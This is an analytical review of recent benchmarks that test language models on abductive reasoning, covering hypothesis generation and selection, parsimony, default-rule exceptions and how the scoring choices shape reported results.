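The main current evidence comes from *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, November 2026), which tested eight language models on 27 datasets. Twenty-one of the datasets are static, meaning they give all the evidence at once. The other six supply it over several turns, and scores on them are generally lower still. The models range from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash to small open models such as Qwen-3.5-2B. *AbductionBench* used 50 items from each dataset, and each model answered each static item three times under each of two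 prompts, one asking for the answer directly and one asking for written reasoning first. Where a written explanation had no formally checkable answer, another language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged whether it matched the gold answer, the single answer that counts as correct.

Salimi and colleagues conclude that proposing an explanation is harder than recognising it. Averaged over models and prompts, accuracy on ART was 84.5 per cent for choosing an explanation and 38.2 per cent for writing one. On e-CARE, the figures were 82.8 and 47.5 per cent.

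These numbers are rougher than they look. With 50 items, a model whose true accuracy is 50 per cent could easily score from 36 to 64. Asking each question three times or testing eight models doesn't make the items more representative. The researchers read samples of the judge's decisions and revised its instructions, but they did not systematically measure how often the judge was right. They also left out datasets that current models had nearly mastered, which lowers the overall averages. None of the eight models was among the strongest available in late 2026, so the results don't show how large the gap is for the strongest models.

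### How much of the gap comes from the scoring?

Part of the gap between recognising and proposing explanations comes from lucky guesses. ART and e-CARE offer two options per item, so guessing alone gets about half the items right. Suppose a model answers some share of the items correctly without guessing and guesses on the rest. That share needs to be only 69 per cent to score 84.5 per cent on ART, and about 66 per cent to score 82.8 per cent on e-CARE. This rough correction shrinks the gap from 46 points to 31 on ART and from 35 points to 18 on e-CARE.

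A bigger problem is that the judge is instructed to give zero to any explanation that names a different cause from the gold answer. In the holiday item, a model might write that the couple spent the day clearing out the garage. This would explain the evening on the couch just as well as the bicycle ride in the gold answer, but under the instructions it should score zero. It would help to know how often people's own explanations match the gold answer under the same rule. I expect the rate to be low, since there are many ways to spend a day off.

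The benchmark study in the survey *Wiring the 'Why'*, from April 2026, suggests how much the rule matters. Salimi and colleagues tested eleven models there, on 300 ART items and several hundred from e-CARE. They asked an LLM judge whether each written explanation was valid, and the judge did not see a gold answer. On that rule the gap disappears for GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, which did slightly better at writing than at choosing:

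| Test | Model | Choosing (%) | Writing (%) | What counted as success in writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Average in AbductionBench | 84.5 | 38.2 | Same explanation as the gold answer |
| e-CARE | Average in AbductionBench | 82.8 | 47.5 | Same explanation as the gold answer |
| ART | GPT-5.4 | 87.2 | 94.0 | Any valid explanation |
| e-CARE | GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 93.6 | Any valid explanation |

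The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, also did about equally well at both tasks on ART, scoring 65.8 per cent at choosing an explanation and 64.6 per cent at writing one.

An explanation can be valid without being the best one, so these figures may overstate the models' ability. But the judge also compared explanations in pairs. It preferred GPT-5.4's to the human reference on 71.3 per cent of ART items, and to those of paid volunteers 84 per cent of the time on UNcommonsense. An LLM judge may favour prose like its own, although the UNcommonsense judge was instructed not to. The two studies used different models and items, so subtracting one study's score from the other's doesn't give the true gap. Still, most of the gap on everyday stories seems to come from the scoring.

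### Diagnosis without a list

Medical diagnosis gives better evidence of a real difficulty in proposing explanations, because a patient's record names a particular disease. The survey gave models patient cases from DDXPlus and asked them either to rank a list of candidate diagnoses or to name three diagnoses without a list. GPT-5.4 had the right disease in its top three 98.7 per cent of the time with the list and 63 per cent without it. All eleven models scored between 36 and 48 percentage points lower without the list, and the drop was not consistently smaller for larger models.

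Some of this loss may also come from the scoring. The judge accepted synonyms but rejected broader or narrower names for the disease, and a list shows the model how specific to be. Several diseases can fit the same symptoms, too. But the measure is the same in both versions, and the loss is large even for models that rank almost perfectly. Most likely, models often recognise a diagnosis that they would not have proposed. The list had protected them from what van Fraassen calls a bad lot, a set of candidate explanations that leaves out the true one.

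Neither study shows whether a model failed to generate the right disease or generated it and then rejected it. Salimi and colleagues suggest testing the whole process and recording where the errors arise. A researcher could ask a model for ten candidate diseases, check whether the right one is on the list, and then ask the model to choose from it.

Models' accuracy at recognising good explanations fell by an average of 10.6 points when AbductionBench allowed more than one option to be correct. The drops ranged from about 4 points for Qwen-3.5-27B to 28 for Qwen-3.5-2B. A model only has to find the best option when exactly one is correct, but when several may be, it has to judge whether each is good enough, as Musgrave and Lipton required. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which gives no credit unless the model selects exactly the right set.

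### When does it help to reason first?

In AbductionBench, prompting models to write out a chain of thought before proposing an explanation raised the mean score of four models and left the other four about the same or slightly worse, though the effect depended on the task.

Written reasoning helped most where a model had to chain premises or findings together. In NeuLR and ProofWriter, the model supplies a fact missing from a small logical theory. Written reasoning raised Qwen-3.5-4B's score from 13.3 to 68 per cent on NeuLR, and that of Gemma-4-E2B, a small Google model, from 15.3 to 52.7 per cent on ProofWriter. On MedCaseReasoning, a set of diagnostic cases, Qwen-3.5-4B rose from 23.3 to 42.7 per cent. The Qwen figures are less reliable, because those models often failed to finish their reasoning and the scores count only completed answers. But seven of the eight models improved on NeuLR,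 so the benefit isn't limited to Qwen.

Writing out their reasoning often made models' open-ended proposals worse. On UNcommonsense it improved none of the eight models, and Qwen-3.5-2B's score fell from 34.7 to 18.7 per cent. On a test of proposing mechanisms in materials science, GPT-5.6-Luna's score fell from 76.7 to 64.7. The largest fall was on UniADILR-HGc, where Gemma-4-E4B's score went from 40 to 2.7. Salimi and colleagues count UniADILR-HGc as open-ended generation, but it is a formal task that requires an exact answer, and Gemini-3.8-Flash improved on it from 72 to 76. Gemma-4-E4B is a small model, and its score could have fallen so far because it had trouble giving its answers in the required form.

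*Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could work out secret rules added to chess, poker, dice and blackjack from records of the games. In the poker games, for example, five consecutive prime numbers beat three of a kind. The task resembles hypothesis generation because the model has to propose a rule that would account for the results. Most models identified over 90 per cent of the ordinary rules. On one secret chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55 to 65 per cent, while the corresponding reasoning models, which write out long reasoning by default, scored below 25 per cent.

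Jin and colleagues explain this with a simple model of how errors build up. Let e be the distance between the model's current belief and the right answer. After step k of the reasoning, it is

e(k) = (1 − γα) × e(k−1) − γε

Here α measures how relevant the step's question is, γ how far the model moves in response, and ε the random error in its answer. A relevant question shrinks the old error, an irrelevant one leaves it unchanged, and a misleading one, with a negative α, makes it grow. Every step also adds some new random error. So the expected error falls and then rises as the reasoning gets longer, and there is a best length at which to stop. That would fit the results on proposals, where unhelpful questions are easy to pose and hard to notice.

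The equation is an idealisation, though, and the experiment has two weaknesses. GPT-4o judged the answers and was also one of the models being tested. The DeepSeek comparison set a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model against the much larger DeepSeek-V3, so size may account for some of the difference. AbductionBench gives some independent support, since accuracy fell once written reasoning went beyond about six steps, but harder items also tend to produce longer reasoning, so difficulty may explain some of the fall.

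### A system that only chooses

AbductionBench also includes a system that isn't a language model: Jev, a commercial system from TypeSafe AI. Jev takes a question with a fixed set of options and returns a choice with probabilities, but writes no text. TypeSafe AI has not disclosed Jev's architecture or training data.

On short items, Jev did about as well as the language models. It scored 88 per cent on e-CARE, where only two of the sixteen language-model results were higher, and 86.7 per cent on ART. Over six choosing tasks, it averaged 62 per cent. When answering directly, the four small language models averaged 48.3 to 59.3 per cent, and the four large ones 64.7 to 74.5 per cent. A system can therefore do well on ART without writing out a comparison of the hypotheses, so a language model's high score there is weak evidence that it compared them.

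The systems' scores differed much more on long cases. Jev got 36 per cent on True Detective, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four suspects, while the best language model got 73.3. On DiagnosisArena, a set of difficult medical cases, the scores were 50.7 and 74.7. To solve the department store murder, a reader has to combine several times and places and rule out three people, and no single clue makes Justin Tanner look guilty.

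Language models have improved quickly on such cases. In the April survey, GPT-5.4 solved 42.9 per cent of the True Detective puzzles when asked for the answer alone, slightly below the human average of 47. It scored 60.8 per cent on MuSR's murder mysteries, below the older GPT-4o's 68 and far below the human score of 92.1. The 73.3 per cent in AbductionBench is well above the human average on True Detective. However, that result covers only 50 puzzles, and some of the solutions may have been in the models' training data. Even so, long cases test selection better than ART does, since Gemini-3.8-Flash already scores 94 per cent on ART and people score 91.4.

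## Do models find the simplest explanation when the facts are invented?

Some researchers test models on artificial worlds, which are small sets of invented facts and rules that the model receives in full. The model can't have memorised whether dalpists are rainy, for example, because dalpists are made up. Artificial worlds also reduce disputes over the correct answer, because a program can check whether a hypothesis explains the facts and can often find the simplest one that does. The designers still have to decide what "simplest" means, and they have made different choices.

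### A tree of invented concepts

Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, introduced a benchmark called InAbHyD. (Occam's razor is the traditional name for the preference for parsimony.) A program generates each puzzle in four steps:

1. It builds a tree of concepts. The top concept might be "dalpist", with rompuses, sarpers and gergits as kinds of dalpist. Each concept also gets properties and named members, so the complete world might include "Dalpists are rainy" and "Amy is a rompus". The number of levels in the tree, called its height, sets the difficulty.
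2. It hides some of these statements. They are the hypotheses that the model should recover.
3. It generates observations that the hidden statements would explain, usually about three for each.
4. It turns the remaining statements and the observations into English, which GPT-4o then rewrites in more natural prose.

In one puzzle of height two, the model is given the facts that rompuses, sarpers and gergits are dalpists, that Amy is a rompus, that Pamela is a sarper and that Jerry is a dalpist. The observations to explain are that Amy, Pamela and Jerry are rainy. The hidden statement, "Dalpists are rainy", explains all three observations.

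Sun and Saparov classify this puzzle as induction because the answer generalises from individual cases. In puzzles they classify as abduction, the model might be told that dalpists are liquid, rainy and brown, and that Jerry is all three. It should infer that Jerry is a dalpist. Other puzzles ask for a missing link between two concepts, such as "Dalpists are rompuses", and harder puzzles combine all these types.

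An answer counts towards strong accuracy only if its hypotheses exactly match the hidden ones. It counts towards weak accuracy if it explains every observation, however clumsily. Weak accuracy is so lenient that a model could achieve it by copying out the observations, since "Amy is rainy" trivially explains the observation that Amy is rainy.

The quality score measures how economical an answer is. It is zero if the answer leaves any observation unexplained. Otherwise, one counts how many times each hypothesis appears in the proofs of the observations, and calculates:

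quality = (average uses per hypothesis in the model's answer) ÷ (average uses per hypothesis in the simplest answer)

Sun and Saparov illustrate this with real animals. The simplest answer has three hypotheses: Fae is a tiger, all mammals are hairy, and all rodents are mammals. Each helps to explain three observations, which makes nine uses. Suppose that a model gives these five hypotheses instead:

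| Hypothesis | Uses |
|---|---|
| Fae is a tiger | 3 |
| All mammals are hairy | 3 |
| All rats are mammals | 2 |
| All squirrels are mammals | 1 |
| All cats are hairy | 1 |

The five hypotheses are used ten times in total, an average of 2 each. The simplest answer averages 3, so the quality is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. The model has split the claim about rodents in two and added a claim about cats that the claim about mammals already covers. Without the claim about cats, the answer would have nine uses for four hypotheses, and its quality would rise to 0.75.

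The simplest answer can be riskier than a more complex one. "Dalpists are rainy" implies that gergits are rainy, although nobody in the puzzle has observed a gergit. Claiming only that rompuses, sarpers and Jerry are rainy would explain the same observations with less risk of being wrong. Sun and Saparov defend the quality score with a Bayesian argument, but it assumes that a theory with fewer axioms always has a higher prior probability. That assumption is reasonable in these puzzles because the program hides general statements, but it gives no reason to think simpler explanations are more probable elsewhere.

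Sun and Saparov also compared the score with human judgment. Three people with graduate training in science or engineering each chose the best of three candidate answers to 100 puzzles. The majority's choice had the highest quality score 79 per cent of the time. Guessing would have matched the majority 33 per cent of the time, and a rule based on length 51 per cent. However, Sun and Saparov had instructed the three to prefer the most concise hypothesis. Their agreement with the score shows that it tracks conciseness reasonably well, but not that people would prefer concise explanations without being told to.

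### Valid answers, but not the simplest

Sun and Saparov tested seven models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, o3 and GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3 70B, and a version of Llama trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. With one hidden statement and a tree of height one, the models generally scored above 80 per cent on both weak and strong accuracy. Scores fell as the trees grew taller, but they fell less when the model only had to work out what kind of thing somebody was. On trees of height four, Gemma 3's weak accuracy was nearly 50 per cent on that task and about 10 per cent when it had to find a missing link between concepts.

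Puzzles with several hidden statements were much harder:

| Tree height | Average number of known facts | Average number of observations | Average number of hidden statements | Results without worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 | Accuracy above 80% |
| 2 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 3.5 | Accuracy below 50%, except for GPT-4o |
| 3 | 25.5 | 15.2 | 4.6 | Lower accuracy and quality |
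| 4 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 6.6 | Weak accuracy at least 20%; strong accuracy and quality very low |

The fall between heights one and two is surprising, because the average puzzle gains only half a hidden statement. But at height two, a statement can apply at more than one level, so the model has to identify whether the observations are about dalpists or rompuses.

GPT-5.4 and o3 did consistently better than Llama 3 70B when Sun and Saparov prompted all three to reason step by step. GPT-5.4 and o3 often had nearly perfect weak accuracy on the shorter trees, but their strong accuracy was clearly lower and fell faster as the trees grew. So they could usually explain the observations but often missed the simplest explanation. GPT-5.4 was the newest model in the study, and OpenAI has released stronger ones since.

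Inspecting 200 responses by hand, Sun and Saparov found four common errors:

- The model gets a relation backwards, for example by proposing that all mammals are cats when the hidden statement is that all cats are mammals.
- It adds unnecessary hypotheses. In one puzzle, every dropant is a gomper, and the model proposes both that every gomper is rainy and that every dropant is rainy.
- It repeats an observation as if it were a hypothesis.
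- It mentions a concept, property or individual that isn't in the puzzle. This usually happened when the name came from a worked example in the prompt.

Sun and Saparov used GPT-4o to classify a larger set of responses. By its classification, unnecessary hypotheses were the most common error at every height. In these cases, the model's answer includes the right general statement but also a narrower one that the general statement makes redundant.

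Some of the failures may have happened because it was unclear what sort of answer the researchers wanted. Models had higher strong accuracy and quality on trees of heights three and four when they were given eight worked examples with trees of the same height. Sun and Saparov suggest that the examples taught the models how to move around the tree, but the examples would also have shown that the answer should be the most general statement. Eight examples with the easiest trees made no significant difference, which suggests that the models needed more than a reminder of the format.

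Sun and Saparov conclude that current models can't match "human-level parsimony". Their results don't support this comparison, because nobody asked people to solve the puzzles. The human judges only chose between finished answers, which is hypothesis selection, while the models had to generate hypotheses as well. Models could also take a shortcut on the puzzles with one hidden property, since the answer is always about the concept at the top of the tree.

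### How far should an exception reach?

Many real explanations concern what logicians call default rules, which normally hold but have exceptions. "Birds fly" is a default rule, and someone who sees a flightless penguin has to revise it. The useful exception covers all penguins. If she made an exception only for the penguin she saw, she would still expect the next one to fly, and if she made an exception for all birds, she would lose her correct predictions about sparrows.

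The example comes from *DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026), a benchmark that takes its facts from the Gene Ontology, a database about what genes do. These facts are real, but each task supplies everything the model needs. In some tasks the model restores a missing fact or rule. In others it adds an exception that removes one wrong prediction and keeps all the others. A program then recomputes what the revised theory predicts, so any exception with the right consequences gets credit.

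GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 336 tasks in the test set, but so did simple programs. The checker rejected 34 of the 36 exceptions that the researchers deliberately made too broad. However, it accepts an exception that names only the case at hand, the equivalent of exempting one penguin, so a perfect score can't show that a model knows how far an exception should reach. Cooper and colleagues recognise this and are developing a version in which the exception must also cover other relevant cases.

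The low scores are uninformative for a different reason. Four other models failed a total of 1,054 times. In 652 cases the answer broke the rules for responses, and in 366 it hit the length limit. Only 36 failures were properly formed answers that didn't solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 133 of the 336 tasks with one style of prompt and all 336 with the other, although the logical problems were identical.

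### One exception rule for many worlds

*ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) makes it harder for a model to succeed with an exception that fits only a single case. Each puzzle contains several small worlds, usually six to nine, and the model has to write one exception rule that works in all of them. Each world has 9 to 12 objects, two properties, P and Q, and two relations, R and S. One default rule is that anything with relation R to something with property P normally has property Q.

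To make the letters easier to follow, suppose R means "shares an office with", P means "is ill" and Q means "coughs". The default is that people who share an office with someone ill normally cough. Ann and Carl work at different companies. Each shares an office with someone ill but doesn't cough. If S means "was vaccinated by" and both were vaccinated, the model could propose that vaccinated people are exceptions. The real puzzles contain only the letters, so a model can't rely on knowing what vaccines do. Each puzzle also allows only certain letters in the rule. Otherwise, a model could just define the exceptions as people who share an office with someone ill and don't cough.

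In a companion benchmark, *INDUCTION* (2026), the model sees which objects belong to a category and has to find a formula for it. In ABD, the model has to decide both which objects are exceptions and what they have in common, so the task is closer to abduction.

Batzoglou treats missing facts in three ways:

- With full observation, there are no missing facts. Anything that the puzzle doesn't list as true is false.
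- With partial observation, some facts about R and S are unknown, and the rule passes if at least one way of filling them in makes it work. If nobody knows whether Ann had the vaccine, the model may assume that she did.
- With sceptical observation, the rule has to work however the unknown facts turn out. A rule that relies on Ann's having had the vaccine fails.

A model could satisfy any of these conditions by calling everybody an exception, so Batzoglou also measures how many unnecessary exceptions its rule makes. A solver, a program that finds exact solutions to logical constraints, calculates the smallest number of objects in each world that must be exceptions. The gap is the number of exceptions under the model's rule minus this minimum. Suppose only Ann breaks the default in her company, but three people there had the vaccine. The vaccination rule makes exceptions of all three and the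 minimum is one, so the gap is two. When facts are missing, the count fills them in the most favourable way under partial observation and the least favourable way under sceptical observation.

Eleven models each attempted 600 puzzles once, between January and March 2026. Their instructions were to look for a short, valid rule with few exceptions. Batzoglou then tested each rule on five worlds that the model hadn't seen. The size of a rule is roughly the number of symbols in it, so "was vaccinated by somebody" would have a size of five.

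| Model | Rule works on given worlds (%) | Gap per world | Average size of rule | Rule works on new worlds (%) | Gap per new world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8 | 1.05 | 14.7 | 62.2 | 2.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 98.0 | 1.30 | 12.3 | 69.7 | 2.37 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 95.9 | 1.55 | 10.8 | 80.6 | 2.64 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2 | 1.51 | 11.0 | 82.2 | 2.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.2 | 1.25 | 22.0 | 61.5 | 2.45 |
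| Grok 4 | 89.4 | 1.21 | 17.1 | 59.1 | 2.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2 | 0.42 | 65.9 | 24.8 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 3 | 76.9 | 1.23 | 16.6 | 49.6 | 2.13 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.5 | 1.84 | 11.1 | 64.8 | 2.85 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8 | 3.04 | 6.9 | 19.0 | 4.01 |
| Hermes 4 | 2.3 | 2.80 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 4.71 |

The gaps are measured only for the rules that worked. Formatting matters much less here than in DeFAb. A program couldn't read 3.4 per cent of the answers, while 21.7 per cent were readable rules that failed.

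The five models that solved more than 90 per cent of the puzzles make about 1 to 1.5 more exceptions per world than the solver's minimum. This gap is large, because Batzoglou kept only worlds in which the minimum was at most a fifth of the objects, or one or two exceptions. But it exaggerates how badly the models did. The solver can pick exceptions one at a time in each world, whereas the model needs a single rule, and there may be no permitted rule that reaches the minimum. Batzoglou built each puzzle around a planted rule, and judging by the figures, even this rule makes about 0.5 more exceptions per world than the minimum. Opus 4.6 makes about 0.5 more exceptions per world than the planted rule, and DeepSeek-Reasoner makes 1 more.

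GPT-5.4 came closest to the minimum, but its rules were very long. With full observation, they had an average size of 106, and only 18 per cent of them worked on the new worlds. Batzoglou attributes this to case-splitting, in which a rule uses a long series of special conditions to pick out the exceptions in the given worlds. Case-splitting resembles the ad hoc rescue of the rain hypothesis. An explanation can therefore make few exceptions but describe them in a needlessly complicated way, so the gap is a poor measure of explanatory quality unless one also looks at the length of the rule.

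When several models had solved the same puzzle, 85 per cent of the rules no longer than the planted one also worked on the new worlds, compared with 28 per cent of the longer ones. Short rules have an advantage in ABD partly because the planted rules come from a library of fairly short formulas and Batzoglou rejected worlds that those rules didn't fit. The result is therefore not good evidence that simpler explanations are more likely to be true in general.

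### Two ways to fail on new worlds

Some rules still work on the new worlds but make more exceptions than they need to, which Batzoglou calls parsimony inflation. Others stop working, which he calls brittleness. Batzoglou reports that inflation is the main failure with full and partial observation, where the rules that still worked typically made about one more unnecessary exception per world than before. With sceptical observation, the rules that still worked made only slightly more unnecessary exceptions, but many more rules failed. Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 99 to 49 per cent and Gemini 3.1's from 98 to 52.

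This makes sense, because a sceptical rule has to hold for every way of filling in the missing facts, and a single combination can defeat it. But the division is less neat than Batzoglou's summary suggests. With partial observation, Opus 4.6 fell from 98 to 51 per cent, almost as far as with sceptical observation. That model seems to be brittle when facts are missing in either way.

Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek-Reasoner generalised best, with short rules and slightly larger gaps on the given worlds. Batzoglou used each company's default reasoning settings and gave each model one attempt per puzzle, so small differences in rank don't mean much. The difference between these two models and GPT-5.4 is too large to dismiss for that reason. Judged only by the number of exceptions in the given worlds, GPT-5.4 was the best explainer, but its rules were among the least likely to work in other worlds.

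### Noticing a change and naming it

In ABD, the model is told that something is wrong with the default rule. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) tests whether models can notice a problem themselves and then explain it. Its benchmark, Elenchos, gives the model a formal system, such as the lambda calculus (a minimal language for defining and applying functions), and a second version in which the researchers may have changed one or more rules. The model must determine whether any rule was changed (detection) and, if so, identify the change (attribution).

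The models often detected that a system had changed but had trouble identifying the changes. They did substantially worse when several changes interacted, and frequently found only some of them. Giving the models more room to reason improved their results modestly, a finding Steiglechner and colleagues describe as preliminary.

Attributing an error to a particular fault is harder than detecting the error, because it requires ruling out every other fault that would have produced it. Suppose a calculator gives 2 as the answer to 3 − 5. This one answer shows that something is wrong, but several faults would explain it. The calculator might always subtract the smaller number from the larger, or it might subtract correctly and fail to display the minus sign. Entering 3 − 5 + 1 would distinguish these two faults. The first would give 3, and the second would give 1, because the calculator would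 display the true answer, −1, without its minus sign.

Faults are also harder to find when one hides another. If the calculator always subtracts the smaller number from the larger, subtraction never gives a negative result, so a second fault in how it multiplies negative numbers will rarely show up in calculations that begin with a subtraction. Someone who finds the first fault has explained everything she has seen and has no obvious reason to look for another.

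Some difference between the two scores is inevitable, because a model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question about whether anything has changed, but is unlikely to guess the altered rule. The size of the difference therefore matters less than the fact that models often miss the cause even when they have noticed the effect. People who oversee real AI systems need to be able to notice a change and identify its cause.

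### How much do invented worlds tell us about ordinary explanation?

A doctor doesn't get a complete list of relevant facts, and the simplest diagnosis may be wrong. Results from invented worlds may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model would do in a clinic. Sun and Saparov accept that success on InAbHyD doesn't imply success on real tasks.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that a benchmark test only the ability it is meant to measure and use a representative set of tasks. It is hard to do both when the ability is explanation. Knowledge helps a doctor to explain a fever, so a test that removes the influence of knowledge also removes much of what makes an explanation good. Dalpists are invented, so a hypothesis about them can't fit well or badly with background knowledge or resemble a familiar explanation, and it doesn't include a mechanism that makes them rainy. The puzzles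 mostly reward parsimony, so a model trained to do well on them might get worse at medicine. An elderly patient with a cough and a sore knee probably has two unrelated problems, and a doctor who insisted on a single cause would often be wrong.

Failures are also hard to interpret. A puzzle of height four contains about 47 facts about creatures such as frompors and twimpees, and a person without a pencil would probably lose track of them. People find Wason's card puzzle harder in its abstract form, but few would conclude from this that they can't reason. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the related worry that it may be unfair to criticise models for relying on prior beliefs in purely formal problems, since people rely heavily on theirs in everyday reasoning.

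These are good reasons not to treat a low score as proof that a model can't explain things. The puzzles still have some value, because real explanation also involves keeping track of many facts. A hospital record or a server log can contain more than 47 facts, and a model that loses track of them will give bad explanations even if it has the relevant knowledge.

Successes are more informative, because models should do badly with invented concepts if they only imitate explanations, as Floridi and colleagues believe. GPT-5.4 and o3 explained nearly all the observations on InAbHyD's shorter trees, and most of the stronger models in ABD found working rules for worlds described only by letters. The models can't have found these answers by recalling facts about the subject. The format may have helped them, though, since Sun and Saparov borrowed their sentence patterns from an earlier deduction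 benchmark, and similar puzzles have been online for years.

Presenting the same problem in both familiar and invented terms would test the imitation view better, but neither InAbHyD nor ABD does this. The familiar version would need facts that common knowledge doesn't settle, such as which of a company's offices use a particular supplier, so that the model couldn't recall the hidden statement.

The errors in these puzzles also suggest what to look for in ordinary explanations. Suppose three servers crash overnight, an hour after they all installed the same faulty update. A model that attributes the first crash to a full disk, the second to a memory fault and the third to a network problem has made the mistake Sun and Saparov saw most often, using several narrow hypotheses where one general hypothesis would do. An engineer could test for this mistake by telling the model about only two of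 the crashes and checking whether its explanation also covers the third.

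## How should an explanation be scored when several fit the evidence?

Suppose a hidden rule turns 1, 10 and 100 each into 1. It might reverse the digits (100 becomes 001, which is 1), divide each number by itself, or always give 1. If the gold answer is "reverse the digits", a model that proposes either of the other rules is marked wrong, even though its rule fits all the examples.

In *GEAR*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks routinely mark hypotheses wrong even when they fit the evidence as well as the accepted answer. They collected rules that models had proposed from one to four observations, kept those that fitted every observation, and tested them on up to four hidden cases. They conclude that conventional scoring marks about 80 per cent of equally plausible hypotheses wrong.

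The rules are "equally plausible" only in the sense that they all fit a handful of observations. A hidden case adds new evidence, and a rule that fails it is false. But the scoring wrongly treats a false conclusion as a bad inference. Someone who has seen only a wet pavement may reasonably infer rain, even if street cleaners wet it. Comparing a model's answer with a gold answer can show whether the model found the truth, but it is a poor test of whether the model reasoned well from the evidence it had.

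Scoring on hidden cases can also be too lenient. In ACRE, a set of puzzles about which objects switch a device on, the hypotheses that passed four hidden cases still made, between them, an average of about 1.5 different predictions for each possible input. Some hypotheses that earned full credit must therefore have disagreed with each other.

### Scoring a set of hypotheses

GEAR needs no gold answer. A model writes each hypothesis as a short program, f, that turns an input into a predicted output. It then has to write another that differs from those before it, and so on. The researchers run all the programs on a fixed sample of inputs, S. If P(f) is the set of input–output pairs that f predicts on S, the measures are:

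- Consistency: f gives the right output for every observation.
- Generalisability: the share of the sample for which f predicts anything, |P(f)| ÷ |S|. A program that merely lists the outputs for 1, 10 and 100 does badly. Reversing digits works for every whole number, dividing a number by itself works for everything except zero, and "always 1" works for everything.
- γ-diversity: the average number of different predictions per input. This is the number of distinct pairs that the whole set of hypotheses predicts, divided by |S|.
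- β-diversity: the average dissimilarity between two hypotheses. For f and g it is 1 − |P(f) ∩ P(g)| ÷ |P(f) ∪ P(g)|, or one minus the share of their combined predictions that they have in common.

He and colleagues work through a case with two hypotheses and three inputs:

| Input | Prediction of f₁ | Prediction of f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |

Both hypotheses predict something for every input, so each has a generalisability of 1. Together they predict four distinct pairs, giving a γ of 4/3. They share two of the four, so β is 1 − 2/4, or 1/2. The table also shows that the next experiment should test input 2, the only input for which their predictions differ.

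The study tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025, including OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini and open models of up to 72 billion parameters. Its 1,500 problems came from 400 puzzles, each shown with different numbers of observations. Each model kept proposing hypotheses until three were bad. A hypothesis counted as bad if its program didn't run, contradicted an observation, or agreed with earlier hypotheses on at least 80 per cent of the sample.

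The models produced 50,340 hypotheses, of which only 17,835 were consistent with the observations. Another 28,159 contradicted at least one observation, and 4,346 didn't follow the required format. o1 and o4-mini did best, with roughly two to four more consistent hypotheses per problem than the other models. Open models of around 70 billion parameters produced consistent hypotheses only about 20 per cent of the time. Diversity fell as the number of observations rose, which makes sense because each observation rules out some hypotheses. Larger open models were not reliably more diverse than smaller ones. Generalisability averaged about 95 per cent, so it did little to distinguish between hypotheses.

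### Is a diverse set a good set?

He and colleagues deliberately drop the word "best" because, they argue, IBE never specifies what makes an explanation best. They return to Peirce's idea of abduction as producing hypotheses, so GEAR tests hypothesis generation but not selection. Testing generation is still useful because a varied set of candidates is less likely to be van Fraassen's bad lot. But a model could score well on GEAR and still be unable to pick out the most credible of its hypotheses.

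It could also score well with silly hypotheses. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Until that date, every emerald examined is both green and grue. "All emeralds are grue" fits the evidence, covers every emerald, and disagrees with "all emeralds are green" about the unexamined ones, so it would score very well on GEAR's measures as a second hypothesis.

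He and colleagues do offer evidence that their scores are useful. When they compared pairs of consistent hypotheses, in most settings the one with the higher GEAR score was more likely to pass the hidden cases. The score included how much diversity a hypothesis added to a small starting set. However, they had discarded any starting set in which a hypothesis already passed. This almost guarantees that a hypothesis with different predictions has a better chance of passing, because every hypothesis in the starting set fails.

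They also trained small models to raise their GEAR scores. After training, Llama 3.1 8B solved 6.5 per cent of held-out puzzles within three attempts, up from 0.4 per cent. But the share of its answers in the required format also rose, from 15 to 97 per cent, which may explain much of the gain.

### Finding every hypothesis that fits

GEAR can't show what a model has missed, because nobody knows how many consistent programs exist. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses problems small enough for a computer to list every admissible hypothesis. In one task, the model learns which parts of a network change when an experimenter disturbs each part, and has to find every pattern of causes that would produce those results. If disturbing A changes B and C, and disturbing B changes C, then A may affect C only through B, or also directly. The other tasks involve stacks of blocks seen from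 above, and logical rules linking the traits of two parents to an outcome.

Validity is the share of a model's proposals that fit the observations, and uniqueness is the share that don't repeat an earlier proposal. Recovery is the share of the admissible hypotheses that the model finds. If a model answers the question about A, B and C by giving the same correct network twice, its validity is 100 per cent, but its uniqueness and recovery are each 50 per cent.

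GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 recovered at least 95 per cent of the admissible networks and block structures in the original tests. Chen and colleagues then gave them problems with 160 networks or 125 block structures. Every proposal was still valid, but recovery fell to between 58 and 79 per cent because the models kept repeating earlier proposals.

A short calculation explains why asking for more proposals may not help. Suppose there are M admissible hypotheses and the model has probability p(h) of producing hypothesis h on each attempt. After N independent attempts, the expected recovery is

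(1 ÷ M) × Σ [1 − (1 − p(h))^N]

where the sum runs over all M hypotheses. A hypothesis with a probability of one in a thousand has only about a 15 per cent chance of turning up in 160 attempts. The formula is a simplification, since the models could see their earlier proposals and might have avoided them. In practice, though, tripling the number of attempts on the hardest logical rules did not reliably improve recovery. The models were also poor judges of when they had finished. On a puzzle with 40 admissible rules, GPT-4o found nine and claimed to have covered the possibilities systematically.

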